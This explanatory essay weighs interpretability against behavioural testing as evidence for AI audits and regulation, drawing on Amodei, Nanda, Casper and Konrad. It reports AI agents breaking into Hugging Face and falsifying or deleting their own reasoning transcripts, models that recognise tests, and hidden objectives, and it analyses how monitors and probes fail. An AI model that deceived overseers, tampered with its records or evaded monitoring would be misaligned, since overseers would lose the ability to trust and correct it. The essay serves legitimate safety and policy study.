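An auditor with the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail. An auditor with only black-box access has to search by trial and error. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working with open-weight models first, then trying the attacks on the closed ones. White-box access also lets auditors disturb activations directly, which may expose a failure before anyone has found an input that triggers it. They can also train the model a little further (fine-tuning) to see whether harmful abilities the developer suppressed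 come back.

In all of these cases the auditor uses white-box access to produce a failure and then observes it in the model's outputs, so the evidence is still behavioural. A regulator could therefore require white-box access without relying on anyone's interpretation of activations.

Casper and colleagues also want to use internal evidence directly. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might worry that a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could detect from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be adapting to it. This would be stronger evidence than a set of balanced answers. But an auditor can't try every classifier, and a capable model that has just read "I'm a conservative" will probably represent that fact even if it doesn't adapt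 its answers. The auditor would then need patching to find out whether the model uses it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit. Black-box tests provide concrete evidence about the actual system, work for any design and are easy to repeat. The paper adds that their results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but an agent that recognises audits can behave differently during them. The paper's position is otherwise compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, who regard white-box access as an addition to output tests. They call it necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit, and warn that a weak audit can do harm by creating unwarranted trust in the system.

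Developers object that their models could leak if auditors get deeper access. Casper and colleagues propose three safeguards: interfaces that run an auditor's analysis without releasing the weights, secure rooms at the developer's offices, and legal duties like those of financial auditors. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. In January 2026, Casper co-wrote a proposal for giving outside evaluators more access when they test for dangerous capabilities. Casper and three colleagues from the audit paper, Lee Sharkey, David Bau and Max Tegmark, also contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which treats the reliability of internal methods on large models as an unsolved problem.

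### Amodei's case for a brain scan

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set a more ambitious goal, a "brain scan" for AI models that would be likely to find many kinds of problem, including lying, power-seeking and weaknesses in safeguards. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that outputs are unreliable evidence about deceit because deceit is what testers are looking for. He compared such testing to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may produce an informative answer but not one that anybody would rely on. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind soon replied that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI either.

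Amodei's essay also explains why even imperfect internal evidence might be worth having. Machine-learning researchers test a model on data they kept out of its training, and Amodei wanted interpretability to serve as a similar held-back test of a model's values. Ordinary safety training rewards a model for appearing well behaved, so good behaviour afterwards may be only an appearance, but it does not train the model's activations to look good in the same way. He therefore advised developers not to train models directly on interpretability results, or consult those results too often while adjusting a single training run.

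Internal evidence has this advantage only as long as developers leave it out of training. If a regulator required a good probe result before a model could be sold, developers would have a reason to train models on probe results. Amodei didn't address that danger, but he opposed a mandate because he thought the methods were too undeveloped for anyone to know what a law should demand. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

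In 2025 Amodei thought interpretability was the most likely source of conclusive evidence that AI is dangerous. By September 2026 he was convinced that AI development needed to slow, and one of his two reasons was the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, which had broken into Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the planned access as comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessors, and by November the first evaluators had started work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still says that whether people can control a model depends partly on their ability to look inside it. But the five principles he proposes for legislation do not include internal evidence as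 a separate requirement. They are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace of development.

Anthropic's researchers have found more practical reasons to examine models' internals. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. The company has also had to investigate real misconduct by its models, including cyberattacks on outside systems, and such investigations often depend on what a model was representing when it acted. The team wants to use interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour during training as well as in use. By Amodei's rule, the method will lose some independence each time developers change training in response to the results.

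### A pilot with numerical thresholds

Seth and Sankarapu agree with Amodei that a mandate would be premature, and call mechanistic interpretability necessary but not yet sufficient. They ask lawmakers to say plainly what behavioural tests can establish and to set different standards for decomposable and absence claims. They also propose a voluntary pilot that would add internal evidence to the work of existing evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, which now mostly test behaviour.

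The developer first states a claim of the form "the model reliably does Φ in context C", where the evaluator can check Φ on examples the developer has not seen. For example, the claim could be that a model refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The developer then supplies ordinary refusal rates and three kinds of internal evidence.

| Evidence | What it should show | Minimum |
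|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The activations reveal whether a prompt calls for refusal | AUROC of 0.95 on unseen cases of concealment |
| Activation patching | Disabling certain components makes the model refuse less | An effect of 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rate |
| Comparison before and after training | The probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training | Any increase above zero |

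AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random prompt that calls for refusal than to a random prompt that does not. A probe that is no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5. The threshold of 0.95 comes from work on detecting deception, in which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and others reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 in 2025.

The evaluator or another independent body sets these minimums in advance, and the developer can agree to stricter ones but not weaker ones. The evaluator then reruns the developer's code inside a secure enclave, hardware that keeps the weights sealed. Both sides agree beforehand on the amount of computation, such as one day on a single high-end chip. The evaluator publishes the result even if the rerun doesn't reproduce the developer's evidence. Seth and Sankarapu hope that by 2028 a developer could include a certificate from a 72-hour audit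 of this kind in a submission under the EU's AI Act.

The thresholds are less demanding than they seem. Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests on average, and the rate varies between batches of prompts with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Disabling the chosen components then has to lower the rate by only 3 points, to 95%. The developer would pass this part of the audit even though nearly all the refusals would still happen without those components. The third minimum is even weaker, because any increase satisfies it.

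Current technology also limits the pilot. According to Seth and Sankarapu, secure enclaves can handle probes and smaller patching experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but full patching on models with 405 billion or more is not yet feasible. Comparing a model before and after training is also not yet feasible when it requires the original model, which developers are reluctant to share. A near-term pilot might therefore have only two of the three kinds of evidence.

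The pilot also tests a different kind of claim from the one that motivates it. It concerns refusals to help with weapons, which evaluators can test directly from a model's behaviour. The proposal excludes claims that nobody can check on examples, and "this model has no hidden objective" is hard to state in a way that can be checked like that. If the bank already suspected that the model was pushing insurance, it could fit a probe for that, but it has no labelled examples of a goal that nobody has thought of. A successful pilot would usefully show that outsiders can reproduce internal evidence about refusals, but it would not settle whether a model lacks a hidden objective.

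### The risk of a new false assurance

The objection Seth and Sankarapu take most seriously is that regulators who standardise internal evidence might replace one kind of fragile assurance with another that looks more scientific. A probe can give perfectly reproducible results without detecting what the model actually uses, and disabling a component can have the predicted effect even if that component isn't responsible for safe behaviour in general. Developers could also train a model to have a tidy internal representation of refusal that satisfies the audit but has little effect in real use.

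They reply that the pilot does not treat any single result as decisive. The probe tests for a correlation, patching tests for a cause, and the comparison shows when the mechanism appeared. Agreement among all three is harder to produce, by accident or on purpose, than one good score. If outsiders cannot reproduce the evidence to the required standard, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to narrow the claims that developers are asked to support.

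The second part of the reply is more convincing than the first. The three results are not fully independent, because the comparison may track the same direction that the probe uses. If the training examples lead the probe to detect alarming vocabulary instead of dangerous requests, both results will be wrong. Rerunning the developer's code would not expose the mistake. Patching is a better check, but only on the prompts that someone chose to patch. But narrowing the claims would reduce false assurance even if every internal method failed.

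Seth and Sankarapu also describe three developments over the next two to three years that would change their minds. Evaluators might routinely catch hidden objectives before release without internal evidence. The three internal methods might prove no better in pilots than good behavioural tests at telling a well-aligned model from a sophisticated misaligned one. Oversight bodies might come to accept evidence of sound procedures as sufficient support for claims that catastrophic risks are absent. Seth and Sankarapu would take any one of these as a sign that the gap is temporary, and any two as a sign that their proposals are misdirected.

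### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for avoiding opaque models where possible. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she objects to deploying an opaque model and explaining it afterwards, usually with a second, simpler model that approximates the first. If the simpler model matched the original in every case, the original would be unnecessary. If it matched in 90% of cases, it would misdescribe the original's decisions on 20 of the bank's 200 applicants, and someone who read only the explanation couldn't tell which 20.

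Rudin's alternative is a model whose complete rule people can read. One of her examples concerns COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS may draw on more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a rule that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, this rule was about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone can see which factors it uses and object to some of them, such as sex and age.

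She disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns, such as income or number of previous loans. She sees an advantage in the underspecification that worried D'Amour and colleagues, because when many different models fit a data set about equally well, at least one of them is often simple. She therefore suggests forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs as well. A milder version of the rule would require anyone who sells an opaque model to report the accuracy of readable alternatives.

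This is a better solution for the bank's original choice than a probe or a patching experiment. A loan officer could read "approve anyone who lives in Northgate" and reject the rule before testing anything. Amodei cites mortgage lending as a field where a legal duty to explain decisions keeps opaque models out, and hopes that interpretability will let them in. In Rudin's view, the lender should first have to show that it needs an opaque model.

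Rudin's criticism also applies to circuits that researchers trace through a substitute network, unless they confirm the result on the original model. But her remedy requires a readable model that does the job about as well, and nobody has built one that matches a large language model at conversation or programming. The bank can restrict what the agent that sells insurance on the side can do, replace it with a simpler system for the lending decision, or try to find out how it works internally.

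## The view that tested performance and accountable institutions should decide

The bank could also plan for the agent's failures without examining its internals. Someone would have to notice them, customers would need a way to complain, and a named person would need the power to switch the agent off. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that permission to use an AI system should rest on arrangements like these and on evidence that the system does the particular job well.

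They accept that knowledge of a model's internals is useful evidence, and call this the open-box principle. They think the fallacy is to make such knowledge the deciding condition. It is unnecessary when people can check the outputs independently. For example, a proof checker applies the same rules to a mathematical proof whoever or whatever wrote it. Such knowledge is also insufficient. Anybody can understand a rule that approves everyone who lives in Northgate, but a bank could still use that rule without testing it on the people it affects, monitoring the results or hearing appeals.

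### Permission for a particular use

An AI system can be good at one task and bad at another that looks similar. Konrad and colleagues cite a field experiment in which consultants using AI were more productive and did better work on many tasks. But on one complex managerial problem, those using AI were 19 percentage points less likely to find the correct solution than those without it. They also cite language models that could recognise letters but not reliably count them. Current models would probably do better on both tasks, but the argument holds as long as some gaps remain and are hard to predict.

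If a model does well at some uses and badly at others, approving it for everything would allow uses at which it fails, and banning it would rule out uses at which it beats the alternatives. Konrad and colleagues would therefore grant permission separately for each organisation's use of a model in each domain. A company that uses a freely available model in its lending would have to show that the model works for lending, even if other companies already use it to draft letters.

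A former chief regulator makes a related case for banks in *When AI models malfunction, address the problem not the math*. When a conventional risk model fails its tests, risk managers can trace the fault to a component, such as out-of-date data, and fix it. Faults in language models are harder to trace in this way, so the former regulator wants governance to focus on outcomes that somebody can act on.

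### Verification Coverage

Konrad and colleagues propose a measure called Verification Coverage. Each of its six components scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the bank applies to use its agent for personal loans of up to £5,000.

| Component | What it asks | The bank's application | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the real use falls within the authorised domain? | 98% of requests are for such loans, and staff handle the rest | 1 |
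| Verifier strength | Can anyone check the outputs? | The bank tracks repayments, and also lends to a random sample of the people the agent refuses | 1 |
| Monitoring maturity | Will anyone detect failures after release? | A statistician compares each month's repayments with the results of a trial | 1 |
| Accountability clarity | Who is responsible? | The head of lending | 1 |
| Contestability | Can people get reasons and appeal? | Refused applicants receive specific reasons and can appeal to a loan officer | 1 |
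| Revocation readiness | What triggers withdrawal, and who acts? | The bank promises to "review" the agent if problems arise | 0 |

The lowest score decides:

min(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) = 0

The bank therefore doesn't get permission, although its average score is 0.83. Konrad and colleagues allow assessors to report a weighted average for convenience, but only alongside the six separate scores. They use the minimum because strength in one component can't make up for the absence of another. For example, the statistician's reports are of little use if nobody has to act on them.

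The bank could fix its application by requiring the head of lending to suspend the agent within a day if fewer than 80% of approved customers are repaying. That rule would have stopped the postcode model, whose repayment rate fell to 69%. With all six scores at 1, the regulator may consider the application but doesn't have to approve it.

The scores depend heavily on the assessor's judgement. Konrad and colleagues suggest measuring domain coverage by the share of requests that fall within the declared scope, but they do not say what share earns a score of 1. They describe the measure as a structured report rather than a validated scale, and rely on independent assessors to prevent abuse.

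They also rated the existing rules in five fields, this time as high, medium or low on each component. Every field has at least one low rating.

| Field | Rated low | Example of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Monitoring | Only 62 of 692 AI devices approved in the United States had a prospective study planned for after release |
| Credit | Monitoring | Refused applicants get reasons, but the public can't see whether a model is getting worse |
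| Employment | Revocation | New York City requires a bias audit but sets no condition for withdrawing a tool |
| Autonomous systems | Contestability | Companies report crashes, but pedestrians have no route of appeal |
| Criminal justice | Everything except domain coverage and accountability | Courts may consider secret risk scores |

None of these sets of rules would secure all six components alone, so an organisation would have to add whatever was missing. The proposal is therefore stricter than a developer hoping to avoid interpretability might expect. Konrad and colleagues support it by arguing that institutions have long managed expertise whose inner workings nobody can see, but their ratings weaken that argument because they find that the institutions now overseeing AI are incomplete.

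### Regulation that does not rely on benchmarks

Stanovsky and colleagues also want regulators to govern uses, but they have much less trust in pre-release tests. Models often do well on a benchmark by exploiting accidental patterns in its data without learning the task. Stanovsky and colleagues object that laws require "robust" or "reliable" systems without specifying a test that would establish either.

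They want human experts to oversee high-stakes uses, which would include diagnosis, driving and legal decisions, and auditors would examine what the system does in real use. Other uses, such as summarising text or recommending content, would carry warnings like the labels on hazardous household products. Regulators could assign a use to either group without following the details of each new model.

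This scheme depends heavily on the human expert. If the bank's loan officer approves whatever the agent recommends, the review adds nothing, so Stanovsky and colleagues call for research on interfaces that keep experts from approving recommendations automatically. They disagree with Konrad and colleagues about why regulators should look at uses. Stanovsky and colleagues see it as a way to cope with not knowing what drives a model's behaviour, so a breakthrough in interpretability might lead them to accept requiring approval of models before release.

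### Reliability without transparency

Doctors often rely on treatments that nobody fully understands. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible mechanisms have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because theory predicted fewer recurrences of cancer, until trials showed that the theory was false. If careful trials can justify using a treatment, perhaps they can also justify using a diagnostic program.

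The same reasoning applies to a well-known case that people usually cite in favour of interpretability. A neural network trained to predict deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as safer than average. They were safer, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The prediction was right about who was likely to die under present practice, but dangerously wrong as a guide to who could do without intensive care. On this view, the remedy is to validate the program for one of these uses and forbid the other.

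Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give a general theory of when people may believe the results of a process they can't follow. They wrote about scientific computer simulations, which run through far too many steps for anyone to check. They adapt process reliabilism, a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, as follows:

A person is justified in believing a claim if they believe it because of the results of a reliable simulation.

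A reliable process tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares it to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes a good cup tomorrow more likely than a lucky good cup from a bad machine does, even if the drinker doesn't know how either machine works.

Goldman's theory doesn't require the drinker to show that the machine is reliable either. Durán and Formanek find this too permissive for science, and ask researchers to give reasons for thinking a simulation reliable. They name four sources of such reasons:

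- verification that the program correctly solves the intended mathematical model, and validation of its results against the real world;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether models with different structures give the same result;
- the record of earlier successes and failures;
- expert judgement, which they consider weak by itself.

Each source has to be reliable too, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

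*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning, but some of the four sources are weaker there. Scientists can verify a climate simulation against the existing equations it implements, but the bank has no such equations for creditworthiness. Robustness analysis can also mislead when models learn from the same data. The bank's two credit models agreed on all 200 past applicants even though they relied on different factors.

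A good record supports a prediction only if future cases resemble past ones in the ways that matter. The bank's postcode model was reliable until people moved house, and the bank would have worried about the move only if it had known what the model relied on. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* treats opacity in medical AI as a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that models generalise, or to combine the judgements of doctors and machines well. A reliabilist can reply that the bank should have monitored its applicants for changes. That would have helped, but the bank would first have had to decide which changes to look for.

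Maya Krishnan questions the demand for interpretability in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that the term has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a given technical method achieves it. She adds that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination, and that there may be better ways to get that. For example, a bank that wants to know whether postcode affects its decisions can submit the same application with two different postcodes and compare the decisions.

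Krishnan also distinguishes causes from justifications. A person who answers "why did you say that?" by describing which of their neurons fired has given a cause but no justification, and a trace of a neural network may also give only a cause. This is a good objection to offering a refused applicant a circuit diagram. It matters less to an auditor looking for a hidden objective, who wants to know what caused the behaviour and would distrust a justification. Pedeferri (2021) notes in a summary of the paper that Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

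### Do people and machines deserve the same standard?

In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. The philosopher John Zerilli and three co-authors reply in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that no human decision-maker meets this standard. A loan officer may dislike a scruffy applicant within seconds, then later give a respectable reason for refusing the loan and sincerely believe it. Zerilli and his co-authors support a right to an explanation, but think it should resemble the reasons people give one another. A bank, for example, would tell an applicant which facts counted against them and what would have changed the decision.

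The Psychologist reports on researchers who similarly conclude that people hold algorithms to a higher standard partly because they overestimate how well they understand human decision-makers. It adds that the researchers' case depends on the algorithm being more accurate, which someone has to show in each field.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that people are as opaque as machines but denies that the two should therefore be treated alike. Human thought processes evolved slowly and are similar from person to person, and people have observed their results for a very long time. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals, so they may fail in ways that no human would, including new forms of discrimination that are harder to detect than the familiar ones. Hill adds that if new kinds of human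 appeared as quickly and varied as much, nobody should entrust decisions to them either.

This answers the charge of prejudice, since Hill's standard depends on how stable, uniform and safe a decision-maker is, whatever it is made of. But it doesn't show that the remedy has to be transparency. Hill concedes that there might be no relevant difference if people had observed a single, slowly changing kind of AI for long enough and found it as predictable as humans. A reliabilist could therefore accept the objection and ask for longer trials.

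Another defence of a higher standard is that engineers can inspect and redesign software much more easily than anyone can rewire a brain, so they have more responsibility for its faults. When a Boeing 737 Max crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people, the useful explanation was that its control system relied heavily on one sensor, which had failed. Saying that the system "believed" the nose was too high explained little. Neural networks are harder to inspect than that control system, but still easier to inspect than people.

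Those who would hold people and machines to the same standard may also underestimate how informative human reasons are. In experiments on "choice blindness", psychologists asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. Most failed to notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. In follow-up experiments, however, participants later tended to choose the face they had defended. Giving a reason seems to commit people to it, which makes their later decisions easier to predict. A loan officer who refuses one applicant for lack of savings will face criticism if she approves the next with none. An AI system may not be as consistent, but testers can check whether it is.

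### Explanation through interaction

The behavioural scientist Nick Chater and his co-author Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, want this kind of testing to be routine throughout a system's use. People cannot inspect one another's brains, and the reasons they give are often inventions. They can still deal with one another because they question those reasons, point out contradictions and remember what others said before. Chater and Myers propose treating an AI system in the same way. The bank could ask the agent why it refused an applicant and what it would have decided if she had earned £5,000 more, then submit an application with the higher income to check the answer.

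The last step matters most because language models often leave the real influence on an answer out of their written reasoning. The bank can therefore treat the agent's account of itself only as a prediction to check. With enough checks, the bank may learn to predict decisions without knowing how the agent computes them. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, goes further, arguing that black-box interaction is both necessary and sufficient for trust, while interpretability is neither.

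Chater and Myers are more cautious. They acknowledge that people trust one another partly because they share an evolutionary history and have similar minds, and that a capable system might pass every check while trying to deceive its questioners. They limit their claim to practical, everyday trust, and still think that internal analysis matters a great deal for the safety of powerful systems.

### How far the comparison with surgeons holds

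A hospital can let a surgeon operate without having a theory of how she thinks. Konrad and colleagues point out that it relies on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring of results, liability for malpractice and the power to withdraw her licence. They claim only that similar institutions could govern AI systems, not that an AI system resembles a surgeon.

But those institutions can examine surgeons on a small part of their work and infer the rest, because human skills tend to go together. Someone who recognises letters, for example, can also count them. If AI abilities are as uneven as Konrad and colleagues say, examiners can't make that inference about a model. The unevenness that supports limiting permission to one use therefore also weakens the comparison with surgeons, which is supposed to show how permission can work.

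A surgeon also stays the same person after she qualifies, while a developer can replace a model overnight. In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively. A bad surgeon harms her own patients, but a fault in a widely used model can recur everywhere at once, and Stanovsky and colleagues warn that this may go unnoticed. Liability may deter a surgeon who fears losing her career, but with AI it can only put pressure on the company, which then has to control the model.

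A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In a 2025 experiment that Konrad and colleagues cite, Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished records of tests from records of real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Surgeons also know when they are being examined, but they can't fake the skill needed to pass. They could fake good character, which is one reason supervisors watch trainees for years with real patients.

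Supporters can answer much of this by proposing that the bank copy that part of a surgeon's training. The bank could run the agent on 10,000 real applications while loan officers made the decisions. Nothing in the applications would reveal that the agent's answers didn't count. The bank could then let it decide small loans, and raise the limit as its record grew. AI has an advantage over surgeons here, because one copy's record is evidence about every identical copy. The advantage lasts only until someone changes the model, its instructions or its tools, so any such change should lead to a new check.

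Konrad and colleagues also want several independent groups to examine each use, and any disagreements to be published instead of averaged. If nobody has a credible way to check a system's outputs, verifier strength is 0 and the system cannot make consequential decisions by itself, though it may advise a named person who makes them.

They concede much to Seth and Sankarapu on hidden objectives. They accept that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to find a deceptive goal, and they call internal evidence necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. They deny that it should be required in every case, partly because finding a problem inside a model does not mean that anyone can correct it. The bank might not need internal evidence to detect the agent that pushes overpriced insurance, because customers would complain and the bank could compare their policies with what they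 had asked for.

That works because the harm is visible and the bank can refund the money. Monitoring, appeals and revocation work only if people notice early failures and survive them. A model with a faultless record might help someone build a biological weapon just once, and it would then be too late to withdraw its licence.

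## The view that neither kind is reliable alone

If the bank's agent could do irreversible harm, the bank can't wait for complaints to reveal a problem, and its tests may miss a hidden objective. Examining the agent's internals may miss it too. Some researchers think both kinds of evidence are too weak to support confident claims about a very capable model. But the two kinds fail in different ways, so a developer should catch more problems by using both than by relying on one.

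### Nanda's case for a portfolio

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains why he no longer believes that interpretability is the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. Amodei's "brain scan" essay prompted the piece, though Nanda later added that Amodei had not explicitly made a claim that strong.

Nanda rejects the argument that only internal evidence can show whether a model is honest. Its proponents reason that a deceptive model's internal computations would be much harder to fake than its answers. Nanda calls this "an isolated demand for rigor", meaning a strict standard applied to only one side of a comparison. They look closely at the flaws of behavioural tests but assume that internal methods have none as serious.

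Nanda thinks interpretability isn't reliable on its own. Researchers don't know what a model is really computing, so they have to judge their methods by indirect measures. He suspects that models combine some tidy structure with many special-case rules and half-learned habits. He guesses that deception is part of the tidy structure, but he isn't sure. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that researchers can't interpret them with existing tools.

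Proving a negative is especially hard. If investigators examine the bank's agent and find nothing that favours the overpriced insurance policy, they may have missed it. Nanda asks whether they would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to rule that out. He is more hopeful about using internal methods to show that a model is misaligned, but says that failing to show it "tells us little". The same is true of red-teaming, so both kinds of evidence are weak grounds for concluding that a model is not misaligned.

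Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he is thinking of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. He expects imperfect methods to be much more useful on the powerful systems that come before superintelligence. He also admits that large numbers of AI researchers might find methods he can't foresee.

He therefore recommends a portfolio of imperfect defences. On the behavioural side, a second model can read the first one's written reasoning. Testers can edit that reasoning to include a conclusion that the model isn't being tested. They can also question many copies that can't coordinate and look for inconsistencies. On the internal side, probes that need little compute can monitor a model in use, and steering can make the model less likely to recognise a test. Sparse autoencoders can suggest explanations for strange behaviour,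 which researchers then check by other means. An internal method is useful if it provides some information and makes different mistakes from a test, even if it is no more accurate.

### Replies to Nanda

One reader replied that Nanda had understated the case for internal evidence, because it is required, not just helpful, whenever a dangerous model gives the same test results as a safe one. Both can be right, since evidence can be necessary without being good enough. If they are, a regulator might face a safety claim that no available evidence can support.

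Another reader pointed out that methods such as asking a model about its hidden goals have worked well in experiments, but on models that had not been trained very hard to give answers that look good. Commercial developers put far more effort into making a model's outputs seem friendly. In a real product, a model's activations might therefore be more reliable evidence than its outputs, even if experiments show little difference. Nanda agreed in principle, but said he had chosen behavioural methods that might still work after such training. The reader's argument, like Amodei's idea of a held-back test, assumes that developers don't also train on the internal evidence.

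A more ambitious suggestion was to run only the part of a model that people understand. If researchers understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the remaining 0.1%, where a deceptive mechanism might be. Someone objected that existing explanations accounted for at most 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they covered. Nanda doubted that even 99.9% would be enough, because many rules that each make sense might combine into something incomprehensible, but his main concern was whether anyone could understand that much of a model.

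AI control aims to prevent harm even from a system that is trying to cause it. A researcher in that field thought Nanda relied too much on written reasoning, because the most worrying models might reason in a form that people can't read. Developers have since reported that written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, which supports this objection. The same researcher doubted that internal evidence would convince other people that a model was deceptive. A record of mis-sold policies would make it easier for the bank to justify withdrawing its agent than a probe reading would.

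### Correlation and mechanism in medicine

Medicine has a longer history of weighing what a treatment does against how it works. The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that establishing a causal claim normally takes evidence both that the cause and the effect are correlated and that a mechanism connects them. Philosophers call this the Russo–Williamson thesis.

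Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. A correlation may be due to a third factor, as when Northgate applicants repay more often only because they earn more. Evidence of a mechanism helps to rule that out. But a treatment may also work through other mechanisms that nobody has noticed, so only its results show its overall effect.

Heart-rhythm drugs show what can happen when doctors rely on a mechanism alone. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them, believing they would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. It took patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed in a preliminary phase and randomly assigned them to stay on the drug or take a placebo.

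| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from abnormal heart rhythms | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) |
| Deaths from all causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The organisers stopped this part of the trial in 1989. Over an average of ten months, patients on the drugs had died at more than twice the rate of those on the placebo. The doctors had been right that the drugs suppressed extra beats, but the drugs could also provoke more dangerous rhythms.

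A developer could make a similar mistake by removing a direction linked to deceptive answers and relying only on a probe to confirm that it is gone. The model might still deceive people in another way, or more often, and the developer would have to test its behaviour to find out.

CAST is consistent with the Russo–Williamson thesis. Before the trial, doctors had no good evidence that patients on these drugs lived longer, so under the thesis they should have waited. Aspirin and lithium are harder to reconcile with it, because doctors had good reason to think both were effective long before anyone knew how they worked. Defenders reply that the thesis requires evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. A careful trial can provide part of that evidence by ruling out chance and bias. This reading makes the thesis more plausible but less helpful to supporters of interpretability,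 because good behavioural tests might then satisfy both its conditions.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London drew on medicine's experience to argue that tested accuracy should matter more than explanation in AI. Barez and colleagues are closer to Russo and Williamson, because they treat behavioural and mechanistic evidence as complementary. But the comparison with medicine is limited in an important way, because a drug cannot recognise that it is in a trial and behave differently, as an AI system might.

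### How much a second check adds

Suppose that 100 versions of the bank's agent secretly push insurance. Behavioural tests miss 20 of them, and an internal check misses 30. The bank rejects an agent if either check raises an alarm, so the only bad agents it accepts are those that both checks miss. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, then:

share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

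| How the errors are related | ρ | Of the 20 that pass the tests, how many the internal check also misses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 6 |
| Partly shared | 0.49 | 15 |
| Shared as far as possible | 0.76 | 20 |

In the last row the internal check adds nothing, although it would catch 70 of the 100 agents by itself. If it missed only agents that the tests caught, ρ would be negative and no bad agent would get through. The bank therefore needs to know how well the internal check works on agents that pass the tests, which can't be inferred from its overall accuracy.

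The two checks' errors could easily overlap. If the agent thinks about the insurance policy only when it is dealing with a real customer, both checks will miss the problem during a test, because the agent will give a good answer and its activations will contain nothing suspicious. The bank could avoid this by reading activations while the agent serves customers. Errors could also overlap because researchers often train probes on examples of deception they have recognised from a model's outputs. A probe may then miss the same subtle cases that human readers do.

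In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) applies Nanda's point about different mistakes to the break-in at Hugging Face. The outside investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and on messages the agents had posted. The agents had researched how to falsify or delete their transcripts, and had succeeded in small ways in roughly 7% of those the investigators evaluated. Anyone who relies on those transcripts can make the same mistakes, whereas a probe doesn't depend on what the agents chose to write. But Henry's probes detect concepts, not intentions, and he has not yet shown that they work on agents that know about them. The most obvious improvement was to run OpenAI's reasoning monitor, a behavioural check that had not been running.

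Adding a second check also increases false alarms. If the tests wrongly flag 5% of honest agents and the internal check flags 10%, and these errors are independent, the bank will reject 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5% of honest agents. For monitoring, Nanda suggests a method that uses fewer resources, running a probe on everything and a slower check only on what the probe flags. With the same error rates, that would reduce false alarms to 0.5%, but it would catch only 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the bad agents, fewer than either check alone. The probe therefore has to be very sensitive, even if the slower check then has to rule out many false alarms.

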